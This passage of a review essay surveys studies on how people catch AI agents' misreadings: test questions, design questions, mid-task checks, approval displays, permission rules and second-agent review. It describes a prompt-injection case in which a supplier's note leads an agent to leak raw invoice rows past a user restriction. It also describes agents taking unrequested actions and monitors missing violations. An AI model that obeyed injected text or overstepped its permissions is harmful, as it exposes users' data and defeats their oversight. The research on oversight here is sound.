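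Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. The programmers judged AI-written code correctly roughly twice as often with TiCoder as without it, according to *Intent Formalization*, and reported less mental effort. The same paper reports that the generated code's accuracy rose by 46 percentage points after up to five questions. Simulated users answered those questions by consulting a correct program, so the gain would probably be smaller with real users.

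For the accounts job, TiCoder might ask, "Dana has been on parental leave since March. After the job runs, does Dana's account still exist?" The question exposes the misreading, and the administrator can answer it without thinking about the 90-day rule. But TiCoder only asks such a question if the candidate programs disagree. If all ten delete Dana's account, n⁻ or n⁺ is zero, so the test scores zero and goes to the bottom of the list. TiCoder is therefore least likely to ask about a misreading that every candidate shares. The 15 programmers also worked on benchmark problems with set answers, so they weren't checking programs against their own intentions.

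*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to larger changes. The tool, Aporia, asks the user yes-or-no questions about the design, such as whether a conference's software should hide reviewers' names from authors. Each question comes with an argument for each answer and links to the relevant code. Aporia adds the answers to a list, which the user can edit at any time, and turns each answer into a set of tests. In pilot studies, seeing too many questions at once or the full tests overwhelmed people, so Aporia now shows five questions at a time and a short summary of each test case.

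Fourteen programmers added features to an existing program, once with Aporia and once with an ordinary planning agent. Their understanding of the feature matched the finished code more closely with Aporia. This trial comes closer than most to testing for misread intent, because the participants made the design decisions themselves. But understanding what the code does doesn't show that the idea was the user's own. An administrator might understand that the job deletes accounts but have picked up that idea from one of the agent's questions. The questions can also miss requirements. In the researchers' example, the user has to add, unprompted, that administrators are allowed to see every paper.

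Turning an answer into tests can also fail. On *SpecGuardBench*, none of the four coding agents built faithful checks for more than 63% of the tasks. The administrator could give the right answer about Dana and still get a test that doesn't enforce that answer.

### Spreading the review over the task

A person can also help write the plan. In Cocoa, a tool for research work, the person and the agent draft a plan together and then carry it out together. An administrator who had written the step "disable the accounts of people who have left" wouldn't have to find out later that the agent had chosen to delete those accounts. But they would still have to read the steps the agent added, and they might feel they had already checked the plan because they helped write it.

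*When Should Users Check?* tested having users check an agent's work while it was still in progress. The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked having only one check at the end. One said the results were far from what they had intended, and that they could have clarified their intentions if the agent had stopped earlier. When something went wrong, people usually looked through the record from the beginning, found the error, corrected it, and had the agent redo the work from there.

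The researchers built a model from this routine that places checks where they minimise the expected total time. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 5 of a 30-step task. It has to redo 26 steps if the only check comes at the end, but only six if there is a check after step 10. More frequent checks would save more rework, but each takes some of the person's time.

In a trial with 48 people, tasks took about 14% less time with these checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. Nobody compared the checks with a review of the plan at the start, so the trial doesn't show whether they could replace that review. The checks mainly lower L, the effort of fixing a misreading late, in the earlier condition for when a review is worthwhile.

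Pauses during a job could also make a misreading visible. If the accounts job paused after the first ten accounts, the administrator would see ten names, perhaps including someone on leave. Before the pause, the agent would have to list or disable those accounts rather than permanently delete them, because a check after deletion would be too late.

### Arranging the same facts differently

An approval request can look harmless because it omits the relevant facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only." Hostile instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the request doesn't show what the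 file contains.

In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues reported a trial of four ways to present such requests. They assigned 20 unpaid volunteers to each, and every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
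| The details, the user's original restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last two displays contained the same facts. The final one showed, above the buttons, a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and it highlighted the events that supported the statement. People had to judge for themselves whether the attachment broke the restriction.

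Only 40 of the 80 people and 480 of the 960 decisions can be used to measure the effect of the arrangement. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the consequence display than with the log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the arrangement may have made no difference. Most of the fall in approvals of unsafe requests from 55.0% came from giving people more information, which also took them about twice as long to review.

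People's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence display, whereas the Magentic-UI interface had left people more confident when they missed an error. The consequence display didn't help with the most indirect violations, which depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of these 30 violations with either display.

Plan reviewers could likewise see their original request beside the plan, but this only helps if the request makes clear whether the plan is acceptable. "Summary totals only" clearly rules out raw rows, but "Remove inactive accounts" appears to match any plan to delete inactive accounts. In that case, it would be more useful to state the consequence, for instance that the job will delete 312 accounts, nine of which belong to people on leave. Someone would have to do a dry run to find this out, because a plan has no record of events to draw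 on. Even with such a record, the monitor behind this display detected only 89% of violations in a separate test, and reviewers get no warning of the ones it misses.

### Writing rules in advance

People who have trouble judging requests in the moment could decide beforehand what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people with no professional software background. They each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

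One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For another 44, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. The remaining 35 first wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than people who decided case by case (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference wasn't significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Their rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

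The rules settled little in advance, since 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules, which required the assistant to check with a person first. People using the rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about, while people who decided every case approved 40%. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, people approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15.

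It isn't clear why rule-writers approved so much. Their "never" rules had already blocked some actions they might have refused, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But the total was still lower with those automatic blocks included. Perhaps writing rules already made people feel protected. Yan also added 19 of the 35 rule-writers later, without random assignment, but excluding them gave a similar result.

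Before the simulation, Yan asked participants which actions they would want the assistant to take by itself, ask about or never take. In 56 cases, a rule-writer who had answered "never" about an unrequested action was later asked to approve that same action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. This is some of the best evidence that people give up a stated wish when an agent proposes something else. But they may have changed their minds for good reasons, since people can easily be too strict when answering a question about an imaginary purchase.

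Unlike any kind of review, a firm rule works even if nobody reads anything. An administrator who had set the rule "never delete accounts" would be safe from the misreading in the plan. But a broad rule also blocks useful work. The 16 "never" rules in the experiment stopped 31 unrequested actions and 11 that the task required.

### Adding a second agent

Another agent can look for errors before a person does. Developers often advise using a fresh session, because they expect a model that can see its earlier reasoning to justify it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this advice on 30 pieces of work, made up of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the pieces, Song planted five errors in each, and the same model reviewed them under four conditions.

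| Reviewer | What it had | Planted errors found | Reported errors that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| New session with the request | The request and the finished piece | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| New session without the request | The finished piece only | 27.1% | 31.5% |

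Song compared the reviewers on a score that combines the last two columns. The fresh session without the request did significantly better than a repeated review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single review. In an earlier version of the paper, Song claimed that the fresh session had an advantage over all three alternatives. Song later found that this claim was based on the first of three runs. Song also excluded one run of single reviews because its records might not have been the model's own output.

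More rounds of review may not help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a follow-up by Song in which a second round performed worse and produced 62% more false alarms. But when Abdo and Brom had their reviewing agent recheck documents that had changed since passing, six of those reviews reported new blocking defects, though some may have been false alarms.

A fresh reviewer that hasn't seen the request can't find a misreading of it. One that has seen it could notice that "remove" might not mean "delete." Song's trial doesn't show how often reviewers notice such misreadings, because the planted errors were problems such as wrong facts, contradictions and missing parts. Each reviewer found less than a third of these errors, and more than two thirds of the problems it reported were false alarms. A person who receives such a list has to sort the real problems from the false alarms,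 which adds to the work of the review.

### What each method asks of the person

A reviewer catches a misreading only if it is visible, they read the relevant part, and they recognise the error. The methods require different kinds of effort and help with different ones of these conditions. The last column is partly a judgement, because none of the trials measured the three conditions separately.

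| Method | What the person has to do | Condition it could improve |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Say what they want before seeing the plan | Recognising |
| Naming assumptions | Choose a step and say what it takes for granted | Reading, and perhaps recognising |
| Judging examples (TiCoder) | Say whether one result is right | All three, for the cases the tool asks about |
| Answering design questions (Aporia) | Make decisions one at a time | Visibility and reading |
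| Planning together (Cocoa) | Write part of the plan | Reading |
| Checks along the way | Look at partial results several times | Visibility, once work has begun |
| Consequence display | Compare a stated effect with their own wishes | Visibility and recognising |
| Rules in advance | Commit to a limit before knowing the cases | None, though a firm rule can make a catch unnecessary |
| A second agent | Sort real problems from false alarms | Visibility, if the agent has the request |

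Improving only one condition has a limited effect. In the earlier invented example, reviewers caught about 5 of 20 misreadings. They would catch about 8 if every misreading were visible and nothing else changed. Perfect reading alone would also bring the number to about 8, and perfect recognition alone to about 7. These are large improvements, but reviewers would still miss more than half of the misreadings.

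Examples avoid this limit because a single short question can meet all three conditions. They also require the least effort, since the person only has to say whether one result is right. But they can leave cases unchecked, because an administrator may answer five questions correctly and never get the one about Dana.
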